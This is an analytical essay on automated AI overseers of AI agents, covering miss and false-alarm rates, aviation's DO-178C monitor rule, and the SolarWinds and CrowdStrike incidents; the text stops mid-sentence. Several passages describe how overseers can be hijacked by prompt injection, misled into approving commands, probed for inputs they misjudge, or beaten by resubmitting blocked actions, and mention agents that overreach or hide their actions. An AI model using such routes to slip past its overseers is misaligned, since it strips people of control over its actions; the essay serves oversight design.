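# AI overseers of AI agents: how reliable they are, how they can be compromised, and what standard they should meet

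## What an automated overseer does and how its errors are counted

An automated overseer is an AI system that reviews the actions or records of another AI system and can approve, block, flag or report them. The system under review, called the monitored agent, is usually a program built around a language model that carries out tasks for its user, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and buying things. AI companies have put automated overseers into their products and use them in their own laboratories, often to make decisions that people used to make. This raises the question of whether an overseer is, and should be, as reliable as the agent it oversees.

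Programs can be agents to different degrees. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI called a system more agentic the harder its goals, the more complex its surroundings, the better it copes with surprises and the less supervision it needs. Agents are attractive because they need little supervision, but this also makes them difficult to oversee. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. An agent's mistake can therefore delete a database, not just produce a bad paragraph as a chatbot's might.

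Human supervision, the obvious safeguard, works badly. An agent produces its transcript, the record of its instructions, reasoning, actions and results, faster than anyone can review it (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). The same is true of the code that agents write (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025). Making the agent ask permission helps less than one would hope, because people who answer dozens of such requests stop reading them. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Where close supervision remains possible, it is expensive and takes away the autonomy that the customer wanted (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

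Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should redesign their tools around human attention. The laboratories have instead put much of their effort into having a second AI read what the first one does, which it can do faster and more cheaply than any human reviewer. Shavit and colleagues had already outlined this approach.

### Approving, flagging, examining

Overseers do three jobs, which differ in when the review happens and therefore in what a mistake costs.

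An approving overseer decides whether to allow an action before it runs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it may read files, edit one folder and run local commands. It used to need the user's consent for anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews each request to leave the sandbox in the user's place. In the paper's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

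A flagging overseer monitors the agent as it works and raises an alarm so that somebody can step in. Google DeepMind built one for its Gemini Spark agent to respond to accidents such as unintended deletion of data. It grew out of another kind of overseer, an internal prototype that examines records afterwards. The prototype has reviewed about one million coding tasks and passes suspicious ones to people. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), the company found that most flagged events came from agents misreading a request or being too eager to fulfil it, rather than from hostile intent.

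Examining a finished record is the easiest of these, because the harmful act is already in it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests the harder task of predicting such an act before it happens. The researchers generated 1,000 sequences of actions, half of them leading to something unethical, and cut each of those off before the first openly unethical step. Models had to predict which way a sequence would go, and they did better when they saw more of it. On the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 0.815. The human baseline, meaning people's score on the same task, was 0.907. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers excluded annotators who scored below 0.3.

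### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

An overseer can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags. Many papers instead report "recall" or "sensitivity", the share of harmful actions that the overseer catches, so 90% recall is a 10% miss rate. Neither rate means much alone, because an overseer that flags everything has a miss rate of zero but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

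Something close to that does happen. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) asked a mid-sized open model, Mistral-24B, whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, and it judged 99% of the runs to be failures. The probabilities it attached to its verdicts were no better than chance at ranking failed runs above successful ones. Its miss rate alone would still have made it look excellent, because it flagged nearly every run. The test used one model with one bare prompt and looked for unfinished work rather than harm, so it doesn't show how well the best current overseers perform.

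The third number is the base rate, how often harmful actions occur among all actions, and it belongs to the agent and its surroundings. People tend to leave it out, with large consequences. Take an agent that performs 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and an overseer with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
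| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The overseer catches 90 harmful actions and misses 10. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, Bayes' theorem gives

share of alarms that are real = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When *b* is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, *f*. In this example, even if the overseer missed nothing, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting *f* to a tenth while keeping the original miss rate raises the share to about 8%.

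The point is old in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that produces a million log entries a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and falsely flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless entries, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it falsely flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

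That expectation has held up fairly well. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, describe security analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and who regularly miss the ones that matter. In the example, an overseer meant to save people from reading would give them 10,000 false alarms to read, which would take 500 hours at three minutes each.

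Developers can reduce the number of false alarms in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to show the overseer fewer actions. Suppose a sandbox like OpenAI's kept the same 93% of the million actions away from the overseer. Suppose also, generously, that all 100 harmful actions were among the 72,000 left. False alarms would drop to about 720, and one alarm in nine would be real. But the overseer would miss any harm done inside the sandbox, a limit Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge for Auto-review.

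Another option is to check twice. Anthropic runs a light check on all traffic through one set of its filters and a heavier analysis only on what that check flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that this cut the extra computing from 23% to about 1%. In the example, a second overseer with the same error rates, and errors unrelated to the first one's, would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and only about 100 of the false ones. Nearly half the remaining alarms would then be real, but missed harmful actions would rise from 10 to 19.

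Naagarajan and Streif recommend the more modest step of letting the monitor rank runs so that people start with the most suspicious. Ranking suits reviews of old records, but it does not help an approving overseer, which has to answer yes or no before the agent can go on.

How reliable an overseer's alarms look depends on the assumed base rate of harmful cases. *PreAct-Bench* uses 8%, roughly the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, because no figure for agents was available. At that rate, if a detector is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless cases, 44% of its alarms are real. For the million actions above, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its alarms would be real. Even at 8%, none of the seven models that the study compared on this measure had both a miss rate under 25% and at least 70% real alarms. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical sequences,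 while Google's Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two in three of its alarms were false.

### What an imperfect overseer adds

An overseer with a 10% miss rate is still useful. Without it, the agent in the example does harm once in 10,000 actions, or 100 times in a million. If the overseer blocks 90 of those 100 harmful actions, the rate falls by 90%, to once in 100,000.

That figure depends on two conditions. First, the overseer must be able to stop the action, since an alarm that someone reads an hour later comes too late to prevent it. Second, the overseer's errors must be independent of the agent's, so that it is no more likely to miss the harmful actions this agent actually takes than the ones in its test set. If a single cause makes the agent and overseer fail together (a common-cause failure), the gain shrinks and can disappear.

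The agent goes wrong once in 10,000 actions, while the overseer goes wrong on one harmful action in ten and one harmless action in a hundred. These rates make the overseer look far worse than the agent, yet adding it prevents most of the harm. So "as reliable as the agent" cannot simply mean an equal error rate, because the rates count different things. The overseer also wrongly blocks some 10,000 harmless actions, but how much this matters depends on what happens after each block. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials.

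### Three questions inside the word "reliable"

People who call an overseer reliable may mean that it is usually right in ordinary use, that it stays right when someone tries to corrupt it, or that good evidence supports either claim. An overseer can do well on one of these and badly on another.

For ordinary use, the miss rate and false-alarm rate are useful but incomplete measures of an overseer's reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in its surroundings, predictability of its failures, and safety, meaning how bad the failures are. The same division applies to overseers. Without a measure of consistency, a 10% miss rate could mean that the same tenth of harmful actions always gets through, or that each harmful action has a one-in-ten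 chance of getting through every time the agent submits it. In the second case, an agent that kept resubmitting a blocked action would have a 65% chance of success within ten tries. OpenAI's system ends the run after repeated denials, which matters much more if the misses are random.

Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements. Axelsson likewise listed a detector's effectiveness and its resistance to attack as separate questions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, makes a similar distinction for agents between accidental damage and prompt injection, and worries more about prompt injection.

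Prompt injection is text planted in material that an AI reads, so that the AI follows it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Srikumar and Nguyen give an example from 2025, in which text hidden in a web page directed Perplexity's Comet agent to the user's banking site to extract login details. An overseer is exposed too, because much of what it reads comes from the agent or from material the agent has collected. Shavit and colleagues warned early that an injection that takes over the agent could also take over the overseer and keep it from reporting anything.

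A hijacked overseer follows someone else's instructions. A misled overseer still does its own job but reaches a wrong verdict because of what it was shown or told, for instance when the record it reviews omits a crucial step. The two may look identical from outside, since a harmful action goes through in both cases, but they need different remedies. Fuller and more accurate records help a misled overseer but do little for a hijacked one.

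Scores from one setting do not carry over to the other. Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic cases in which an injection had led the agent towards running an attacker's code, leaking secrets or uploading data. That figure measures how often the overseer catches a corrupted agent. It does not show whether the overseer itself can be corrupted, and OpenAI's testers did find ways to mislead it into approving commands. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its own reviewer missed 7% of attacks built to find its weak points, and warns against reading this as the miss rate on real traffic.

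Trębacz and colleagues tested for misses on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The reviewer missed about 10% of the cases involving an overeager agent. To measure false alarms, they used real requests that users had already approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. But the reviewer exists because users approve requests carelessly, so it may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9% and wrong to approve some of the 99.1%. Casper and colleagues list checking the oversight that developers have delegated to AI among the urgent open research problems.

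An overseer's miss rate is hard to measure because harmful actions are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 harmful cases, and the overseer must catch all of them. If 1 in 10,000 real actions is harmful, collecting that many cases takes about three million actions, and someone other than the overseer has to find the harmful ones because a miss raises no alarm. Testers therefore write their own harmful cases, but the miss rate they measure is reliable only to the extent that those cases resemble what agents actually do.

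## The aviation rule for safety monitors, and the argument for equal standards

Aircraft designers face the same measurement problem in a more extreme form. A failure that could bring down an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic that gives 300 test cases for a 1% miss rate, proving this by experiment would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years of flying for one aircraft. The industry therefore judges software mainly by how carefully its makers specified, built and checked it. Its software standard, DO-178C, includes a rule for safety monitors, which watch another system and step in when it goes wrong. The rule is a developed version, for aircraft, of the idea that an AI overseer should meet at least the standard of the agent it watches.

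### How DO-178C grades software

DO-178C is an industry document, not a law. RTCA, an American non-profit organisation, published the first version in 1982. Regulators accept the current version, finished in 2011, as one way, but not the only way, to show that an aircraft's software is fit to fly. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces the document's five software levels to a complete rewrite in 1992. A piece of software's level depends on the worst effect it could have on the aircraft if it misbehaved.

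Engineers start the grading by listing the aircraft's functions, working out what would happen if each one failed, and putting the result in one of five categories. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the frequencies that regulators attach to the three worst categories. The numbers of objectives come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). An objective is something the developer must achieve and document, such as tracing each requirement through to code and tests.

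| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable frequency, per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot safely fly on and land | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: safety margins shrink greatly, or the crew cannot do its job properly | 1 in 10,000,000 | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | – | 26 |
| E | None | – | 0 |

The strictest frequency comes from a rough calculation. Rushby imagines 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten possible catastrophic failures, there are 100 possible failures per aircraft. For none of them ever to happen to any aircraft of the type, each must have no more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per hour.

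Meeting the objectives in the table does not show that software achieves the failure frequency listed beside them, because the objectives concern whether the software is correct, not how often it fails. A developer who meets all 71 has checked the software extensively but has not measured its failure rate. Rushby calls this a conundrum, and the incident record makes him doubt that level A work keeps failures to one in a billion hours. He thinks it may guarantee no better than a 1-in-10,000 chance that a dangerous flaw remains, with extensive testing of whole aircraft supplying some of the missing safety. Two pieces of aviation software that meet "the same standard" have therefore been developed with the same care, but nobody has shown that they are equally reliable.

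### The bargain behind the monitor rule

An aircraft function can fail by stopping or by doing the wrong thing, and doing the wrong thing is often worse. A monitor that cuts off a misbehaving function turns a malfunction into a mere loss. Under DO-178C, a developer who installs a suitable monitor may build the function to the level that matches its loss, not its malfunction. The monitor has to meet three conditions:

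- Its software takes the level that goes with the most severe failure of the function it watches.
- It must detect the faults it exists to detect, in all the conditions where that is necessary.
- The failure that causes the hazard must not also disable the monitor or the protective mechanism it triggers.

The monitor may therefore have to meet a higher standard than the function. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues interpret the rules for air taxis to mean that the function's level can drop, but the monitor must reach the highest level the function would have needed. Ancel (2022), describing NASA research on drones, likewise expects a monitor to be simpler and less likely to fail than the system it watches, and independent of it.

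In an invented example, 50,000 lines of software adjust an aircraft's trim, the setting that holds the nose up or down without constant pressure from the pilot. If the software kept moving the trim when it should have stopped, it could force the nose down, which is catastrophic. If the software stopped working, the pilots would trim by hand, which counts as major in this example. Without a monitor, all 50,000 lines must meet level A. With a 1,000-line monitor that cuts power to the trim motor when the trim's movement exceeds safe limits, the monitor must meet level A, but the trim software can drop to level C. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) gives this split as a typical use of the rule.

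The developer now has to meet 133 objectives instead of 71, but saves work because the strictest ones apply to 1,000 lines of code instead of 50,000. The saving also depends on how serious it would be to lose the trim function. If the loss were hazardous, the trim software could drop only to level B. If it were catastrophic, the monitor would not justify any reduction, because switching the trim off would itself be catastrophic.

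The other two conditions also shape the design. To catch the faults it is responsible for, the monitor needs correct limits for every speed and altitude. To be independent of the trim computer, it needs its own position sensor and a power switch that still works when the computer has frozen.

A real drone monitor described by Torens and colleagues shows why a separate source of information matters. Aircraft broadcast their positions, and a drone can use the broadcasts to avoid them, but a broadcast can be wrong or faked. The monitor therefore compares each broadcast with a reading from the drone's own active sensor. The two must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in distance and 200 feet in altitude, and the monitor must repeat the check every ten seconds. The drone may steer automatically only around aircraft whose broadcasts have passed this check. An AI overseer that reads only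 the agent's own account of its work has no second source to compare it with.

Specialists disagree about how far a monitor can justify lowering the assurance standard for the function it watches. An American industry standard, ASTM F3269-21, allows monitors around functions that have never gone through the usual assurance process. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations, rejects that. It recommends that a monitor's assurance match the severity of the worst outcome it guards against and never fall below that of the system it watches. It also recommends that the watched system still meet all its own assurance requirements, because the two may interact in unforeseen ways. This seems the safer approach to copy for AI, because an AI company rarely knows how much of its agent's possible misbehaviour the overseer covers, and so has little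 basis for deciding how far to lower the agent's own standard.

### What a monitor adds, and how it fails

In the example of the million actions, the overseer cut harm by 90% on the assumption that its errors were independent of the agent's. Aviation researchers distrust that assumption. Two programs written by separate teams still tend to fail together, because some situations are hard for any program. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to avoid this problem for monitors simple enough to have no dangerous flaw.

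They call such a monitor "possibly perfect", and they ask how likely it is to be imperfect, not how often it fails. A flaw is either in the monitor or not, whatever situation the aircraft is in. Engineers can therefore multiply the probability of a flaw by the function's failure rate, which they could not do with two failure rates. This gives an upper limit:

rate of dangerous failures that nobody stops ≤ *M* + *F* × *P*

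Here *F* is the function's failure rate, *P* is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss a failure, and *M* is the rate of failures from parts the function and monitor share, such as a sensor.

Suppose the trim software runs away once in 100,000 hours and the monitor has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a flaw. The product *F* × *P* is then once in 100 million hours. But if both rely on a sensor that fails dangerously once in ten million hours, the total rises to 1.1 times in ten million hours, nearly all of it from the sensor. Cutting the monitor's chance of a flaw to 1 in 10,000 would only lower the total to 1.01, so adding a second sensor would help far more.

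False alarms need to be assessed separately from misses because they are a new risk that the monitor introduces. Littlewood and Rushby consider a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw good enough if the flaw causes misses. If false alarms would have serious consequences, they may want a one-in-a-million chance, unless testing shows that even a flawed monitor would seldom raise a false alarm. Brat and Pai, by contrast, note that higher stakes can make more false warnings tolerable. Which view is right for a particular monitor depends heavily on what happens after the alarm, as two incidents discussed by Littlewood and Rushby show.

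In February 2005, two engines flamed out over Europe on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. The tanks feeding them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled fuel transfers between tanks, and a fault in the active one kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could warn when they fell too low, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed its warning unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. The independent monitor's alarm therefore depended on the system it was checking. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

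In 1997, a false alarm in a monitoring system endangered American Airlines Flight 903. The Airbus A300 was stalling repeatedly and rolling fast. The system was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as physically implausible, and therefore as proof of a broken data connection. It triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of the fault they were looking for. An AI overseer that treats unusual commands as a sign of sabotage could similarly block an agent that is repairing a crashed server.

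Rushby finds that essentially all failures of flight software come from wrong requirements, not programming errors. A monitor that checks whether a function follows its own specification would miss most of these failures. He and Littlewood prefer a monitor that checks what safety depends on, which in the A340's case was how the fuel was spread among the tanks. An AI overseer likewise has to look for harm as well as disobedience, because an agent can follow its instructions exactly and still delete the wrong database.

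### The argument for an equal-standard rule

An equal-standard rule would require an AI overseer to meet at least the standard set for the agent it watches. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. People relax when an overseer is present.
2. A missed harm looks like no harm, so a poor overseer can go unnoticed.
3. An overseer holds powers that an attacker would want to capture.
4. The care that goes into a system should match the worst that its failure can do.

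If these claims are true, a failing overseer can be as dangerous as a failing agent and is harder to notice, so overseers should get at least as much care as agents.

The evidence for the first premise is mostly indirect, and some of it points the other way. Users who approve 97% of an agent's requests were already not very watchful, so adding an overseer can't make them much less so. Shavit and colleagues worried that human approval would become a "rubber stamp" even without a second AI. If a user alone would miss half of the harmful actions, and stops looking once there is an overseer that misses 10%, the share that gets through still falls from 50% to 10%.

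The premise is more convincing as a claim about delegation. People hand over more work, and riskier work, when they believe something is checking it. If the agent then attempts ten times as many harmful actions, a monitor that misses 10% of them lets through as many as would have occurred without it. Designers also sometimes remove human attention themselves, without anyone growing complacent. OpenAI's Auto-review, for example, exists to take the user's place.

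The second premise holds for harms that are hard to notice. A leaked password or a subtle weakness in new code may stay hidden for months, and so may the overseer's failure to catch it, whereas somebody notices when an agent deletes a database. False alarms interrupt people, who complain. Developers therefore hear a lot about false alarms and little about missed harms, which pushes them to make the overseer more permissive. Only deliberate testing can correct this imbalance in feedback.

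An attacker who captures an overseer that approves actions can approve harmful ones, and an attacker who captures one that flags actions can suppress its warnings. The agent can act directly and often holds the passwords, so this alone doesn't make the overseer a better target. But a company usually runs one overseer design across many agents, so someone who learns to control it can bypass the check on all of them and perhaps see everything it reads.

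The fourth premise is DO-178C's principle that the severity of a failure's effects sets the level, which is hard to reject in general. But it applies fully only when the overseer's failure leads to the harm. In the trim example, the monitor needs level A because the developer relied on it when building everything else to level C. If the trim software had also met level A, adding a weak monitor would have left the aircraft about as safe as before, provided the monitor raised no dangerous false alarms. The argument therefore supports a strict standard for an overseer that replaces another safeguard, and a looser one for an overseer added to existing safeguards.

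### Equal in what?

The rule could demand an equal success rate, equally rigorous testing or equal security, which lead to very different requirements. These demands face three objections: an imperfect overseer still reduces harm, spotting an error can be easier than avoiding one, and strict demands may leave agents with no overseer at all.

The most natural reading of the rule, that an overseer must match the agent's success rate, is also the worst. To match the agent in the earlier example, an overseer could miss only 1 in 10,000 harmful cases, and testers would need to run about 30,000 such cases without a miss to demonstrate this. None of the overseers described so far comes near that rate. This reading should be rejected because it would forbid even an overseer that prevents most of the harm, leaving the agent to run unwatched.

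Shavit and colleagues suggest that recognising bad behaviour may be easier than producing good behaviour, in which case a smaller and cheaper model could watch a larger one. That is plausible for an action such as wiping a folder that the user never mentioned. It is much less plausible for an agent that hides what it is doing, or for harm that has not happened yet, which the models tested in *PreAct-Bench* predicted less well than people did. In either case, the agent's success rate is the wrong standard for the monitor, because it is too low if bad behaviour is easy to spot and may be impossible to reach if it is hard.

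In aviation, a common standard means equal rigour. For an AI overseer, it would mean that the developer writes down which harms the overseer must catch, has people outside the team test it against them, and examines it as thoroughly as the agent for harms of the same severity. The rule doesn't set a maximum miss rate. An overseer that misses 10% of harms could meet it, provided the developer had good evidence for that figure and planned around it. The usefulness of imperfect overseers is therefore not an argument against the rule. Nor is the claim that errors are easy to spot, because testing will show whether that is true, and the developer needs to know if it isn't.

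Cost is a more serious problem. Shavit and colleagues point out that using the same model as agent and overseer can double the cost of computing, and that competition pushes companies to cut monitoring to undercut one another on price. Rigorous testing adds to the cost. If a rule burdened only the companies that run overseers, the cheapest way to comply would be to run none.

The aviation rule suggests a solution. DO-178C applies its three conditions only when a developer wants a reduction in level, so a developer chooses whether to build a strong monitor in exchange for the lower level. Similarly, an AI company could run any overseer it wanted as an extra. It would have to meet the equal-standard rule only before using the overseer as a reason to drop human approval, give the agent wider access or release a less reliable agent. Going without an overseer would bring no advantage, because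 the company would have to keep all the other safeguards. Users may still become less careful because of an overseer that the company itself doesn't rely on, so the company would also have to avoid advertising it as protection.

Equal security means that the overseer should be at least as hard to take over as the agent, and that a single attack should not take over both. The first objection fails here because an imperfect overseer reduces harm only while it works for its owner. An attacker who controls it can use it to approve the attack, hide it, or block the people trying to stop it. Skill at spotting errors doesn't protect the overseer much, because a model can be an excellent judge of other systems' mistakes and still follow an instruction planted in the text it reads. Brat and Pai include security among the qualities they expect of an aircraft monitor. They say nobody should be able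 to alter it improperly or extract information through it, and it should not open new weaknesses in the aircraft.

Strict security demands are also less likely to leave agents unwatched, because some of the most useful measures reduce the overseer's access and powers. An overseer that can only answer yes or no, has no passwords and can't run commands is easier to protect and less worth attacking. An attacker could still benefit from its approval, so these limits reduce the problem but don't solve it.

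The objections therefore rule out requiring an equal success rate, but not equal rigour or equal security. A developer could meet the rigour and security requirements and still have a mediocre overseer, which is acceptable as long as nobody relies on it for more than the tests support.

### What does not carry over from aviation

The biggest difference is that nobody can yet put a dependable upper limit on how often an AI system fails. Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for machine-learning components in aircraft, or to show that such components are sound. One group had claimed to calculate the rates but withheld its method. Shavit and colleagues face the same difficulty with agents built on language models, and recommend relying on safeguards such as human approval for high-stakes actions until the difficulty eases.

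Aviation cannot measure a rate of one failure in a billion hours either. Instead, it relies on being able to specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before the system operates, as Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) explain in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They were concerned with software that keeps learning in flight, but a language model raises similar problems even after it has stopped learning. No one can write a complete specification of "harmful", engineers cannot work out from the model's internal numbers how it will judge a new transcript, and tests cover only a sample of the cases it will encounter. Adding objectives to a checklist would not solve these problems, though it would still catch careless work.

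This also removes the mathematical advantage of a possibly perfect monitor. An overseer that misses 10% of harmful actions certainly has flaws, so *P* equals 1 and the upper limit becomes *M* + *F*, which is no better than the agent alone. The overseer may still prevent most of the harm, but knowing how much requires measuring how often it catches this particular agent's harmful actions.

It is also hard to make an AI overseer as simple as an aviation monitor. Aviation can hold a monitor to level A because the monitor is small. Fenn and colleagues warn that simple range checks may not be enough when the monitored function uses machine learning, and each check that engineers add makes the monitor harder to verify. An AI overseer that must decide whether a command matches what the user wanted is about as complex as the agent itself. The nearest thing to an aviation monitor in OpenAI's system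 is the sandbox, which enforces fixed limits without having to judge intentions. Developers could hold a barrier like that to a very high standard and use the AI overseer only to judge actions that have to cross it.

A low failure rate is less reassuring when attackers can look for the failures. If situations arise by chance, an aircraft monitor that goes wrong in one situation in a billion exposes passengers to a one-in-a-billion risk. But an attacker can search for the one text in a billion that an AI overseer gets wrong and, after finding it, use it every time.

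False alarms usually do less harm in software than in flight, so AI developers can accept more of them in exchange for fewer misses. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so when a monitor shuts a function down, something else has to take over. A coding agent can usually stop or, as Codex often did, find another way. But if an agent is halfway through a job that is dangerous to abandon, such as moving a live database, the developer needs to plan a safe way for it to stop, as an aircraft designer would.

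Aviation's record also owes a lot to conditions that AI companies don't share. Rushby attributes it partly to conscientious accident investigations, a small number of experienced manufacturers, and designs that change in steps 10 or 20 years apart. AI companies replace their models several times a year. Each new agent may fail in ways its overseer has never encountered, and each new overseer may lack an ability its predecessor had, so a developer would have to repeat the tests whenever either changes.

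## SolarWinds and CrowdStrike: when monitoring software was the point of failure

Conventional monitoring software can change even more often than AI models do, and its updates caused harm in two well-documented incidents. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers used updates to SolarWinds' network monitor to break into its customers' systems. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security monitor crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with no attacker involved.

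### SolarWinds: a monitor worth capturing

SolarWinds' Orion monitors the performance of an organisation's servers, applications and network devices, and lets administrators manage the devices from one place, so it needs accounts on many of these systems. According to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges", which made it a valuable target. Anyone who controlled Orion could use its accounts on any system that trusted them.

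The intruders entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. They later altered Orion while SolarWinds' systems were assembling it for release, and the company unknowingly offered the altered updates to customers from late March to early June 2020. The intruders did not change the source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the tampering. Only customers who installed the altered updates were at risk, which meant that updating promptly increased a customer's exposure.

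SolarWinds estimated in its *Form 8-K* (2020), its first report of the attack to US regulators, that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an altered version of Orion. It had sent warnings to about 33,000. About five months later, in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the company estimated that the intruders had broken into fewer than 100 customers through Orion. Some customers had downloaded the update but never installed it, others ran Orion on servers without internet access, and the intruders pursued only a small share of the rest. The second estimate relies on a sample of network records, and SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but the estimate was consistent with the government's findings.

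The victims included nine federal agencies. The White House also counted about 100 companies, but BNN Bloomberg's *SolarWinds says Russian group likely took data during cyber attack* notes that this count includes companies breached by other routes. The intruders mainly wanted to spy, but GAO points out that the same access would have let them do far more damage.

The altered updates went undetected for more than eight months, even though a US Justice Department office and the security firm Palo Alto Networks each told SolarWinds during 2020 about suspicious activity connected with Orion. The company could not find the cause, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Court in SolarWinds Case Blows Down SEC's Cyber Enforcement Authority* (2024).

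Another security firm, FireEye, found it after investigating a break-in of its own. FireEye's chief executive told Congress that the investigation began in late November with a minor alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). People often do this when they buy a new phone, but FireEye's staff checked and found that the employee had not done it. More than 100 people worked on the case. After exhausting nearly every other lead, they took Orion's software apart and found the hidden code. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

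Even FireEye missed the intruders for "several months", as Mandia admitted in testimony reported in Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. Other victims learned of the break-in only when somebody told them. The alarm that exposed it came from a system that didn't depend on Orion. Alarms of that sort are nearly always false, so a busy analyst could easily have dismissed it.

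On 13 December, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies in *ED 21-01* to disconnect Orion and not to reinstall it, even with the company's fixes, until they had further guidance. Much of CISA's later advice on rebuilding Orion safely was about making the monitor less powerful. CISA advised agencies to give Orion's accounts only the privileges they needed, cut off its contact with the outside world, and store its logs on a separate system.

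SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different login details, and compares the results, so an intruder would have to corrupt all three in the same way. This protects against a repeat of the 2020 attack, but it would not catch malicious code that someone had added to the source code, because all three environments would include it.

### CrowdStrike: a monitor that stopped everything

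CrowdStrike, one of the firms that helped SolarWinds clean up, installed its monitoring product, Falcon, on the company's systems. Falcon puts a program called a sensor on each computer to detect and block attacks. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this lets the sensor see activity across the whole machine and stop a malicious program before it does damage. The sensor also loads early in startup, before most malware can run.

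An error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program, but an error in the kernel, where the sensor runs, can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike therefore tested the sensor's code thoroughly and released it in stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a quite different process for another kind of update, called Rapid Response Content.

| | Sensor software | Rapid Response Content |
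|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Code, including machine-learning models | Data describing patterns of behaviour for the sensor to look for |
| Checks before release | Automated and manual tests, stress tests, Microsoft's certification | A stress test for each new type of pattern, then an automatic validator for each update |
| Release | CrowdStrike's own machines, then early adopters, then everyone | No staged release |
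| Customer's choice | The newest version, or one or two versions older | No comparable choice |

The difference arose because attackers change their methods quickly, and CrowdStrike wanted to send out new patterns without changing the sensor's code. But the patterns determined what the code in the kernel read, so a bad pattern could crash a computer just as bad code could. Cautious customers who stayed one or two sensor versions behind still received the new patterns. Microsoft's certification didn't help either, because it tested each sensor only with the patterns that existed at the time.

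The fault took almost five months to appear:

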